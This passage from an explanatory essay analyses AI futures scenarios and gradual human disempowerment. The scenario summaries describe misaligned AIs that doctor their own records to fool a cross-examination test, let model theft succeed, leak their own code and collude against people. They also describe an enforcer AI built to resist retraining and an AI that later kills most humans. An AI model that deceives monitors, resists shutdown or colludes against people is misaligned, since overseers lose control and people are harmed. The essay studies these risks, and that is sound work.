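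## The AI Futures scenario: rival superhuman AIs that agree on a treaty

Drexler wanted people to keep rival AI systems from colluding. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which people fail to do this. Three superhuman AI systems, only one of them loyal to people, divide the universe among themselves. Governments then sign a treaty that most of them only partly understand.

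The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario as a sequel to *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast. The scenario is set in 2027, which isn't the group's median date for superhuman AI, but the group thinks events would go much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

### The rivals

| Company | AI system | Whose goals it pursues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain (US) | Agent-4 | Its own |
| Elaris Labs (US) | Elara-3 | Its developers', and later the US government's |
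| DeepCent (China) | Deep-1, later renamed Deep-2 | Its own |

OpenBrain starts 2027 a month ahead of Elaris and a third American company, NeuroMorph, which later merges into Elaris. DeepCent is more than six months behind and catches up partly by stealing OpenBrain's models. Elaris loses ground because it puts off using a faster way of reasoning that its researchers can't read. It adopts the method only once it can train a model that behaves well when using it, and that model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

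Agent-4 is misaligned and expects OpenBrain to find out. Since it handles much of the company's cybersecurity, it lets the next Chinese theft succeed, which puts a copy of it inside DeepCent. Deep-1 also has its own goals, and it expects to lose to whichever American system prevails. The two work together, running hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout DeepCent's research so that neither can easily abandon the other.

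In the United States, a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads the president to order a test in which Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. The test resembles Drexler's idea of rival critics, and it partly works. Elara-3 correctly reports that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The human experts can't be certain which to believe, but they conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The president has it shut down, but by then it has a copy in China.

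In November, Agent-4 arranges for its own code to leak onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, offering to help them resist American dominance. The US counters by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many countries also put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

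### Dividing space

By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to a large arsenal and are working with terrorist groups on biological weapons. They still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and Elara-3, which has far more computing power, will soon outpace them. An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre brings the world close to war, but the US responds with restraint. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement.

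Deep-2 and Agent-4 have little interest in the Earth, so Elara-3 can do what it likes with it. Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The three will design a fourth AI system, Consensus-1, to enforce the split.

Governments need a reason to install Consensus-1, and an arms-control treaty gives them one. Consensus-1 will openly enforce limits on AI development and secretly enforce the division of space. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, while the other two AIs tell their governments only about arms control.

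The treaty takes effect at the start of 2028 and is crude and expensive at first. Governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between many of the remaining chips, and search for hidden data centres and weapons laboratories. Meanwhile, factories produce new chips that can run only Consensus-1. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI progress replaces the ban.

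Consensus-1 is a directive AI in the fullest sense, since nobody can overturn its rulings. The world still has three powerful AI systems with different goals, but it now has what Bostrom calls a singleton, created by treaty much as he had suggested.

### What people get, and what they were asked

People live well under the treaty, with robots, fusion power, a basic income and eventually space travel. Over the following decades, Elara-3's side overthrows the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which learn too late that their AI advisers had betrayed them. Countries join a world government led by the United States. People settle their quarter of space but can never have the rest. This is close to Bales's example of a humanity that flourishes without a say in most of what happens.

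The White House had the most control over this outcome, because it knew the terms and could have rejected them. But Elara-3 had already talked it out of ignoring the threats, and the White House saw no other way forward. American voters didn't know that anyone was dividing up space. China's leaders approved the treaty without having seen its most important clause.

A second opinion wouldn't have helped a suspicious Chinese official, because all three AI systems recommended the treaty. Agreement between advisers with opposed aims is usually a good reason to trust them, but these systems agreed because each gained something from the treaty, and the official had no way to find out what.

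### A Consensus-1 that kills nearly everyone

*AI 2027* has two endings, each with its own Consensus-1. In the race ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite the warnings. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China's leading system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself, and the two agree to support each other against people.

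In the scenario, both AI systems encourage their own side to arm, then in 2029 propose a treaty to end the buildup. The two countries agree to replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposedly meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish but has inherited the goals of the two systems that designed it. People enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income while its factories spread. By mid-2030 people are an obstacle to its expansion, and it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

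In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way and OpenBrain eventually builds an aligned system, Safer-4. Safer-4 makes a deal with DeepCent-2 much like the one in the 2026 scenario, but on better terms.

| | 2026 scenario | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2027*, race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI in the deal | Elara-3 | Safer-4 | None |
| Misaligned AI in the deal | Agent-4 and Deep-2 | DeepCent-2 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 |
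| What the public hears | Arms control | Peace treaty | Peace treaty |
| What people get | Earth and 25% of space | Earth and most of space | A brief period of luxury, then death |

These treaties differ in whether any of the negotiating AI systems had human survival among its goals, but an ordinary person would have trouble telling them apart. In each one, rival AI systems design a common successor, both countries replace their chips under inspection, and the public is relieved.

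People wouldn't soon discover the difference either. In the race ending, Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on people, because waiting makes it more likely to win. People trust it more with each peaceful week, even though a hostile system would behave just as well during that time as a friendly one.

### Why rivals would rather bargain

War destroys things that both sides want. Suppose AI system A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 20% of the resources they are fighting over. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total to A, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they make peace and split the 0.20 saved equally, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. Any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both of them than war.

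This calculation doesn't include people. If they can neither harm nor help either side, they have nothing to bargain with, and A and B can divide everything without them. People then get a share only if one of the AI systems values them and uses part of its own share for them. In the scenario, the system that values people works for a government. Some proposals would instead give every person an AI system that bargains for them.

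The calculation also shows why an aligned system might do badly. Suppose A cares about the people who would die, and counts their deaths as a further loss of 0.20. War is now worth only 0.28 to A, while B still values it at 0.32. Peace saves them 0.40 in total, and splitting that equally gives A 0.48 and B 0.52. B gets the larger share despite being weaker, because war is now worse for A than for B.

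The AI Futures Project says Elara-3 gets poor terms because it hates the destruction a war would cause and, like the people it serves, would rather have a small certain share than gamble on a large one. But a 25% share is very low. If the other side had a 10% chance of winning and war again destroyed 20% of everything, an equal split of the savings would give the other side only 18%. To concede 75%, Elara-3 would have to count the deaths and the danger as a greater loss than all the resources in the universe.

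Such a trade may be less absurd than it sounds, because each side gives up what it values least. Most people would probably give up any number of distant galaxies to save a few billion lives, and an AI system that represented them faithfully would do the same. The rival AIs want galaxies and have little use for the Earth. But an AI system known to think this way invites threats, unless it has already committed to rejecting unfair offers.

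Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its at 0.6, A will want at least 0.64 and B at least 0.48, which add up to more than the whole. They could settle the disagreement by revealing their weapons, but a weapon is often less useful once the enemy knows about it. A reader raised this problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's scenario. The reply was that Agent-4 and Deep-2 planned to attack immediately if the talks failed, so Elara-3 would have had little time to use what it learned. That makes sense for these two, but a system that hoped to keep building its forces in secret would have a reason to bluff or stay silent.

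### Making promises binding

An agreement can also fail because one side will be stronger later. Suppose B has a 40% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance next year. Today's deal gives B 0.42, but next year A could break it and offer 0.18, and B would have to accept. Fighting now is worth 0.32 to B, so B should fight unless A can prove that it will keep the deal. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in B's position because Elara-3 is improving faster than they are.

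Agent-4 and Deep-2 trust each other because neither can ever seize power alone, though each would betray the other if it could. The arrangement with Elara-3 needs a stronger basis for trust, because Elara-3 may soon be able to win alone.

Mutual inspection is the obvious way to check that each side is keeping the treaty. Inspectors can see whether a large data centre is switched off, and tamper-resistant devices attached to servers can show whether anyone is using them to train new AI. But inspection only reveals cheating and doesn't prevent it, and by the time someone discovers it, the cheater may already be too strong to punish. Inspection is also expensive when it requires leaving most of the world's AI chips idle.

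A jointly built enforcer such as Consensus-1 can also stop the cheat. *AI 2027* describes how two sides could install one without either gaining an advantage along the way. They replace their chips in step, starting with the most important ones, so that either side would lose a lot by backing out, even early on. They don't need to find every chip, because once the new system runs on most of them in both countries, a government that wanted to attack would first have to defeat the AI running its own country.

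The designers still have to check one another's work. Consensus-1 must obey the treaty above any later order and resist retraining, so a mistake or a hidden instruction would be very hard to remove. As in Yudkowsky's example, a designer could hide a second AI system inside the design. Elara-3 is building the enforcer with two systems already allied against it, and it has to catch everything they try to hide.

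### Programs that read each other

AI systems might not need an enforcer if they could read each other's code. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each.

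In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players hand in computer programs that can read each other before they choose. If both hand in a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, they get 3 points each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation safe in a single game, without an enforcer or future dealings to protect.

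Requiring identical programs is awkward, because a single extra space in one of them would prevent the deal. In 2014, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues offered a more flexible method. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises why this works.

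Two such programs cooperate when they meet, although each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and therefore cooperate, so the proof would be correct. The programs can prove this "if" statement about themselves. A result in logic called Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the statement itself is provable. So the proof that both cooperate exists, and both programs find it. This works even if different people wrote the programs in different styles.

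Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. A neural network is an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody can yet prove much about what one will do. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets around this by working out how its own circuits function and rewriting much of them as readable code, which results in Agent-5. Even then, a rival would need to know that the code it had read was the code being run. Chips that can run only one approved program would help, but making and checking them would again require factories and inspectors.

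People would be left out of such agreements, as Yudkowsky argued, and they have no code of their own to show in return.

### Language models in these games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could play games of this kind in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They first gave models 239 programs that play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid program names that might give away the answer, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every word that might do so.

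The researchers then had agents built on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, both agents could read the program they had just faced and write a new one. The researchers told some agents simply to score as many points as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped them.

The deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones, but surprisingly, they didn't do much better than their opponents overall. All three types scored best against cooperative agents.

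Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these scores to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, where players moved around a grid and could take coins that lowered their opponent's score, the agents that cared only about their own score replaced both other types. Cooperation therefore depended on the game and on which type was common at the start.

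These results are weak evidence that AI systems could sign a binding treaty. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Such rules work because the players will meet again, but a side that breaks a treaty over the whole universe and wins might never have to face its victim again. An agent that misreads one program in eight would also be a poor judge of whether to disarm.

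The experiments had only two players at a time, so they couldn't show whether two agents would team up against a third. That question may matter more to people living among several AI systems than anything the researchers measured.

### People as allies, or as something to divide

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, argue in a draft paper that people would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. If each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, a takeover by one system gives people a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many systems share power, about 10% of them will be on people's side. Even if most of the systems aren't on people's side, the philosophers think people might be useful members of a coalition, as small states often are in international politics.

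The 2026 scenario partly supports them. If three leading companies each had an independent 10% chance of building an aligned system, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would succeed. In the scenario, one company does succeed, and this saves everyone. A modest share of power could also be enough, because people don't need most of the universe to live well.

People are also valuable allies for much of the story because they own the data centres, the power stations and the weapons. American support lets Elara-3 overtake its rivals, and Agent-4 writes flattering letters to presidents because it needs computers to run on.

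The earlier bargaining example shows how much such help could be worth. Suppose people can raise the chance of victory of whichever side they join by 10 percentage points. A can then expect 0.66 of everything in a deal if they join it, but only 0.50 if they join B. A and B should therefore each be willing to give people up to 0.16 for their help. If the two bid against each other, people could end up with nearly 0.16, leaving A with about 0.50 and B with about 0.34.

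But A and B would do better by agreeing not to bid. Each would gain 0.08, returning them to 0.58 and 0.42, and people would get nothing. The methods that let AI systems avoid a war with each other could also let them make this agreement. Similarly, small states are safer when the great powers can't trust one another. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves instead of competing for its friendship.

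An aligned system would refuse such an agreement because it wants people to have a share. The coalition argument is therefore strongest when at least one system is aligned, which is also when people need the argument least. If all the systems are misaligned, as in the race ending, people must rely on them failing to cooperate.

People may not stay useful to AI systems, either. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) also concludes that several competing AI systems would be safer than one. But in its worst case, AI systems keep people as slaves while they need them, and later don't care whether people die out. In *AI 2027*, people have lost most of their leverage once robots can build more robots. People who want guarantees should ask for them while AI systems still depend on human factories and electricity.

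People might also break up an alliance of AI systems against them by offering one member a better deal. DeepCent-2 betrays China for a few extra percent of space, and it would presumably betray another AI system for a good enough offer. But people would have to make a promise it could believe. A government that learns an AI system is misaligned has a strong reason to switch it off, whatever the government has promised. Laws or treaties protecting AI systems that confess might help, though a system would have to believe that the next government would respect them.

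Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems. Their model of whether one system or several will survive leaves out bargaining. In its simplest form, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and wins if the attack takes less time than the rival needs to catch up and prepare a defence. If the rival is a month behind and needs a week to prepare, the leader has about five weeks to strike. The scenario's companies are a month apart, so if Agent-4 could mount a decisive attack that fast, it would have had no rival left to sign a treaty with.

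### Doubts about the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the scenario a little too fast and too optimistic. He writes that the US might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. He still takes the scenario seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises, in which people act out how governments and AI systems might behave. The scenario's main writer admits that the deal could easily have collapsed, and that he chose the version in which the deal holds largely because that version was easier to work out.

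In the comments on the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader thought Deep-1 was too quick to merge with a more intelligent system that had already deceived its own developers. The main writer replied that DeepCent's staff trusted Deep-1 more than Agent-4 and could have shut Agent-4 down at Deep-1's request, but he conceded that a slower merger would have been more rational. Another reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty in which the US gave up its lead for no obvious reason. He replied that they had few alternatives and that three superhuman persuaders were all urging them to sign.

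The story depends heavily on that second answer. Even the AI systems that out-argued elite debaters left about half of a policy's opponents unconvinced. A treaty needs the agreement of every country with enough computing power to wreck it, and their leaders have advisers, rivals and generals who would argue against it. Fear of war might still persuade those leaders if the AI systems couldn't.

In another objection in the comments, one reader couldn't see why an AI system that failed to follow instructions would want to conquer anything. In the reader's experience, today's models go wrong by being careless or repeating themselves, not by pursuing secret plans. The usual answer is that power helps with almost any goal. But as Bales showed, it takes several more steps to conclude that a system would fight or bargain for three-quarters of space, and the scenario assumes those steps.

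The scenario also assumes that Elaris aligns Elara-3, which is necessary for the happy ending. The main writer says he is more optimistic about alignment than most of his colleagues. If they are right, the same negotiations would be among three misaligned systems, and the treaty would probably be more like the one in the race ending.

Ending all three stories with a Consensus-1 doesn't make one more likely. The main writer took the idea from *AI 2027*. He tried an ending without it and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but says both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether the problems reflect something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. The second of those endings would be worth another attempt, since it is the only one that would have given countries other than the United States a real share in the deal.

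## Economies run by many AI systems that no one directs

In the AI Futures scenario, people lose most of the universe because AI systems deceive them and bargain in secret. People could also lose control without any deception or bargaining, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Companies and governments might hand one job after another to AI because it does each job better, until hardly anything important depends on what people want.

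### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one version of such an economy in 2021 and called it the production web. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell returned to it in 2023, in a passage that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes. In their scenario, competition pushes companies to automate their operations and to trade with other fully automated companies, because automated companies work faster and close deals with each other faster. People never agree on when to slow down. Eventually the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, and neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

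Suppose a mine sells copper to a chip maker, the chip maker sells chips to a data centre, and the data centre rents management software to the mine. The mine once had to keep its miners healthy, and much of its copper ended up in people's kettles and houses. Now robots dig the copper, and kettles and houses account for a tiny part of sales. If waste from the mine spoils a town's water, the mine loses neither workers nor important customers, so only its owners or the law can make it stop.

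Unlike Asimov's Machines, a market makes less steel when buyers want less. In a production web, most buyers are other companies, so mines and steelworks could keep expanding even if people would rather have the land.

Critch thinks this could kill everyone, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. His personal estimate is much higher than most of those in the expert survey described at the end of this section.

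### Why replacing the managers might not help

Critch's most distinctive claim is that the process continues no matter which agents take part. Suppose the AI system that manages the mine cares about the town and pays to clean the water, which makes its copper 5% more expensive. The chip maker switches to a cheaper mine, perhaps one that pollutes another town's water. The first mine shrinks, or its owners install a less careful manager.

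If Critch is right, aligning each AI system with its owner won't solve the problem. Switching off the system responsible won't either, because another would take over its customers.

But a process that survives the replacement of any one agent may not survive a change in all of them. If every mine's manager insisted on clean water, the chip maker would have no other mine to buy from. This could be easier to arrange than it sounds, because most of the managers might be copies of a few companies' models, and those companies could change them all at once. Similar models made poor critics for Drexler's town, but here the similarity would help. However, the developers compete too, and mine owners would have a reason to rent their software from whichever developer refused to make the change.

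### How a difference in growth adds up

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those without it, possibly until they can't compete at all. To illustrate how fast this might happen, suppose firms run wholly by AI make up half the economy and grow 10% a year, while firms where a person signs off on decisions make up the other half and grow 3% a year. After *t* years, the second group's share of the economy is 1.03ᵗ / (1.03ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ), which is 42% after five years, 34% after ten and 21% after twenty.

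If both groups start at 50, the firms with human sign-off grow by 81% over twenty years, to about 90, while the AI-run firms reach 336. People in the slower group may not feel that anything has gone wrong, because their own firms have grown.

The calculation assumes that both growth rates stay constant for twenty years and that no firm switches groups. If firms making up 5% of the slower group gave up human sign-off each year, that group's share would fall to about 6.5%.

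It also assumes, most doubtfully, that human sign-off slows growth permanently. Giving up sign-off might instead make a firm 50% larger once, after which both groups would grow at the same rate. The slower group's share would then fall to 40% and stay there. Which is more accurate depends on the work. If a person takes a day to approve a new warehouse, it opens a day later. But if a firm makes hundreds of improvements in a row, and each must wait for someone to approve the one before, the delays add up.

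A rule requiring every firm to keep human sign-off would remove the advantage of dropping it. The table compares this rule with doing nothing and with a levy that moves part of the AI-run firms' growth to the other firms.

| Policy | Share of the economy with human sign-off after 20 years | Size of the economy, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 21% | 427 |
| No rule, and 5% of the slower group drops sign-off each year | 6.5% | 498 |
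| Levy of 35% on the AI-run firms' growth, paid to the others | 50% | 352 |
| Every firm must keep human sign-off | 100% | 181 |

The rule works, but the economy ends up less than half as large as it would have been. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The rule would also have to bind every country. If countries with half the world's economy adopted it and the rest didn't, then by the same arithmetic the adopters would have 21% of the world economy after twenty years.

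The levy costs much less, provided it doesn't discourage the AI-run firms from growing. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a similar proposal to tax the revenue that AI generates and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

Sign-off can also become an empty formality, as it did for the housing officer with 200 matches to approve in an hour. A firm could obey the rule and still grow at nearly 10% by paying someone to approve everything unread. To protect people, the rule would have to require effective control, which is much harder for an inspector to check than a signature.

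### What people get for being needed

The production web concerns companies. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture, and give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well until now. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to function, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

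In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might also be able to do the tasks people move to.

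Workers may get little warning before wages collapse. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the simulations of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, and employers may stop teaching them, which would make AI necessary sooner.

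*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative losses, in which people get richer but have a shrinking share of the economy and less say in it, from absolute losses, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A relative loss can lead to an absolute one when something people need is in fixed supply. Suppose that people in the growth example live on the income of the firms with human sign-off, and that everyone, including the AI-run firms, spends the same fraction of income on land. After twenty years, people's income has risen by 81%, but the land they can afford has fallen from 50% of the total to 21%. They might have excellent medicines and films but still be unable to afford a house with a garden.

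### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their people. A country that wants skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. But some states that live on oil can do without much of the money they would otherwise raise in taxes, so they have less reason to listen to their people, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

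If AI-run companies paid most of the taxes, every country might come to resemble an oil state, whose government needs little tax from its citizens. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Autonomous weapons would have no ties to the crowd that could lead them to refuse. AI surveillance might also let a government break up protests before they started.

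Laws could become harder to use even under a well-meaning government. If AI systems draft and interpret laws, they may grow so complicated that nobody can apply for a permit or contest a fine without an AI system's help. Politicians might still vote on every law but rely on AI to explain each one.

Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil, and it has remained one, which suggests that a government can keep its democratic habits even when it has less need for taxpayers. But Norway still taxes its people's wages and relies on them to run the country, so the comparison with oil doesn't show what would happen if a state needed its people for almost nothing.

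### Culture that spreads without people

Customs, beliefs and stories have so far spread only through people. Harmful ones could spread too, but those that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, an idea could survive and spread without benefiting the people who hear it, or even while harming them.

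As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about it, so the character entered the text that developers used to train later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney is weak evidence that culture doesn't need people, because people did most of the spreading, and did it because the character fascinated them.

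People's own culture might flourish in such a world and still lose its influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, where artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but little influence over the states they live in. People might also spend more of their time with endlessly patient AI friends, partners and therapists. An individual could reasonably prefer this, but if nearly everyone did, AI systems would shape much of what the next generation believed and valued.

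### How one loss leads to another

The economy, government and culture could in principle correct one another. If wages disappear, for instance, the government can tax AI-run companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Citizens would then depend on the government for money instead of funding it. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and the companies funding them could threaten to move abroad. Citizens who voted for strict limits on those companies would be voting to reduce their own income.

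The companies could also try to change her mind. Most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI. The government could regulate what these sites show, but then it would have more control over what voters know about the government. Giving voters more direct power might not help either, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever AI had done to public opinion.

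There is a precedent in the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. But many countries later taxed cigarettes, banned advertising and persuaded millions of people to stop smoking. *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that influence between the economy, government and culture doesn't inherently favour or oppose human interests. It argues that this time the incentives would push all three in the same direction, and that AI would leave people less time to react.

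Whether the losses would keep growing depends on how strong these connections are. Suppose each point of influence that people lose causes them to lose another half point elsewhere. An initial loss of one point then leads to a half, a quarter and so on, for a total of two points. If each point leads to the loss of another 0.9, the total is ten. The total has no limit only if each point leads to the loss of a full point or more. Nobody has measured this number, so the argument shows that a loss in one area could worsen losses in others, but not that it would end in complete disempowerment.

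Kulveit and colleagues propose some measurements that would help test the theory, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complicated laws have become. If AI took over most corporate decisions and governments remained just as responsive to voters, that would count against the theory.

### Could owners tell aligned AI to protect them?

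Critics can object that people will own the AI systems. If the systems are aligned, a shareholder who doesn't want to become powerless can tell her company's AI manager to prevent that. As with a human chief executive, she can keep control without approving every decision, as long as she can dismiss the manager.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if every AI system followed its instructions, the economy as a whole could drift away from what people want. The shareholder can make her company more careful, but then it loses business to competitors. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution, and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

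The aristocrats are a less frightening example than they seem, however, because many of them stayed rich for generations. Owners can fall behind a rival without becoming poor. Suppose an AI-run company could grow 10% a year but grows only 6% because its owners take money out, while a rival that starts at the same size reinvests everything. After twenty years, the first company has only 32% of their combined size, but it is 3.2 times as large as it was, and its owners have had twenty years of income to spend.

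They would be in danger if the rival could use its greater size to outbid them for land or persuade the government to weaken their property rights. The objection is therefore fairly strong for people who own shares that courts still protect, but weak for people who own nothing and would have to rely on their votes.

A good enough AI system might also help owners act together. The shareholder wants her company to earn more, but she also wants to live in a world where people still matter. An AI manager that pursues only higher earnings will speed up the process. One that pursues both goals could tell her that holding back alone is pointless, and look for other companies willing to accept the same limits. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests using AI delegates to advocate for people's interests, since people may be too slow to do so themselves.

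### Competition under law

Another objection is that competition already takes place under law. A factory could cut its costs by employing children or dumping acid in a river, but where the law forbids this and inspectors enforce it, careful factories don't lose business to careless ones. People could regulate AI-run companies in the same way. In the copper example, a law against polluting rivers would protect the careful mine without anyone needing to change an AI system's values.

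Kulveit and colleagues agree that laws could help, and they propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. But they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will have strong incentives to evade them and because countries that reject them may end up with the most powerful economies. In work they cite, MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that among competing states, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

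That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Countries have kept child labour laws and pensions despite foreign competition, although pensioners don't contribute much to military strength. But pensioners vote, and their working children expect to grow old too. The worry is that AI would weaken this kind of support while making restrictions more expensive.

Current law may even favour the process. An employer has to pay a person at least the minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, but few comparable costs apply to an AI system that does the same job. A government could reduce this difference by taxing wages less and AI more. Stopping gradual disempowerment would take more than that, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing it.

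### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent evidence of expert opinion. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

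One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life or become mentally weaker. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

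Loss of agency wasn't among the five most severe risks, whose average ratings ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce it.

Two of the top five are possible causes of gradual disempowerment.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic steps |
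|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | No higher than 3.44 | At least 5% | At least 5% |

The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts think rules can do quite a lot about competition, which supports the objection that competition operates under law. They judged concentrated power harder to reduce. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on MIT's website, adds that guardrails on AI models alone may do little about competition or the replacement of human labour, which may also need competition policy and labour protections.

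The survey isn't well suited to measuring a slow loss of control. In the growth example, firms with human sign-off still have 42% of the economy after five years, so an expert who fully accepted the theory might expect little harm by 2030. The scale also has columns for deaths, money, rights, democratic norms and privacy, but none for whether people have a say in their future. A rich and peaceful society whose people decided nothing might get a fairly low harm score. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture severe harm from weapons than from gradual social change.

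In their comments, the experts described different dangers. One expected people to depend on AI for emotional support and feared more suicides. Another imagined millions of AI agents forming a system that nobody had planned and that people relied on too much to switch off, which is close to the production web. A third named gradual disempowerment and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with pragmatic steps. An average of such answers combines judgements about different events.

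The probabilities may also be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some panelists had volunteered, and people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer.

The experts also disagreed about who should prevent a loss of agency. One held users mainly responsible, because they choose what to delegate and could learn to do it more carefully. Another held the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible, because their designs determine how much of a decision they leave to the user. Careful users could avoid some of the personal dependence that the survey describes, but they could do much less about the production web, where a person who refuses to delegate may lose her customers to someone who delegates.

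## A personal AI representative for every person

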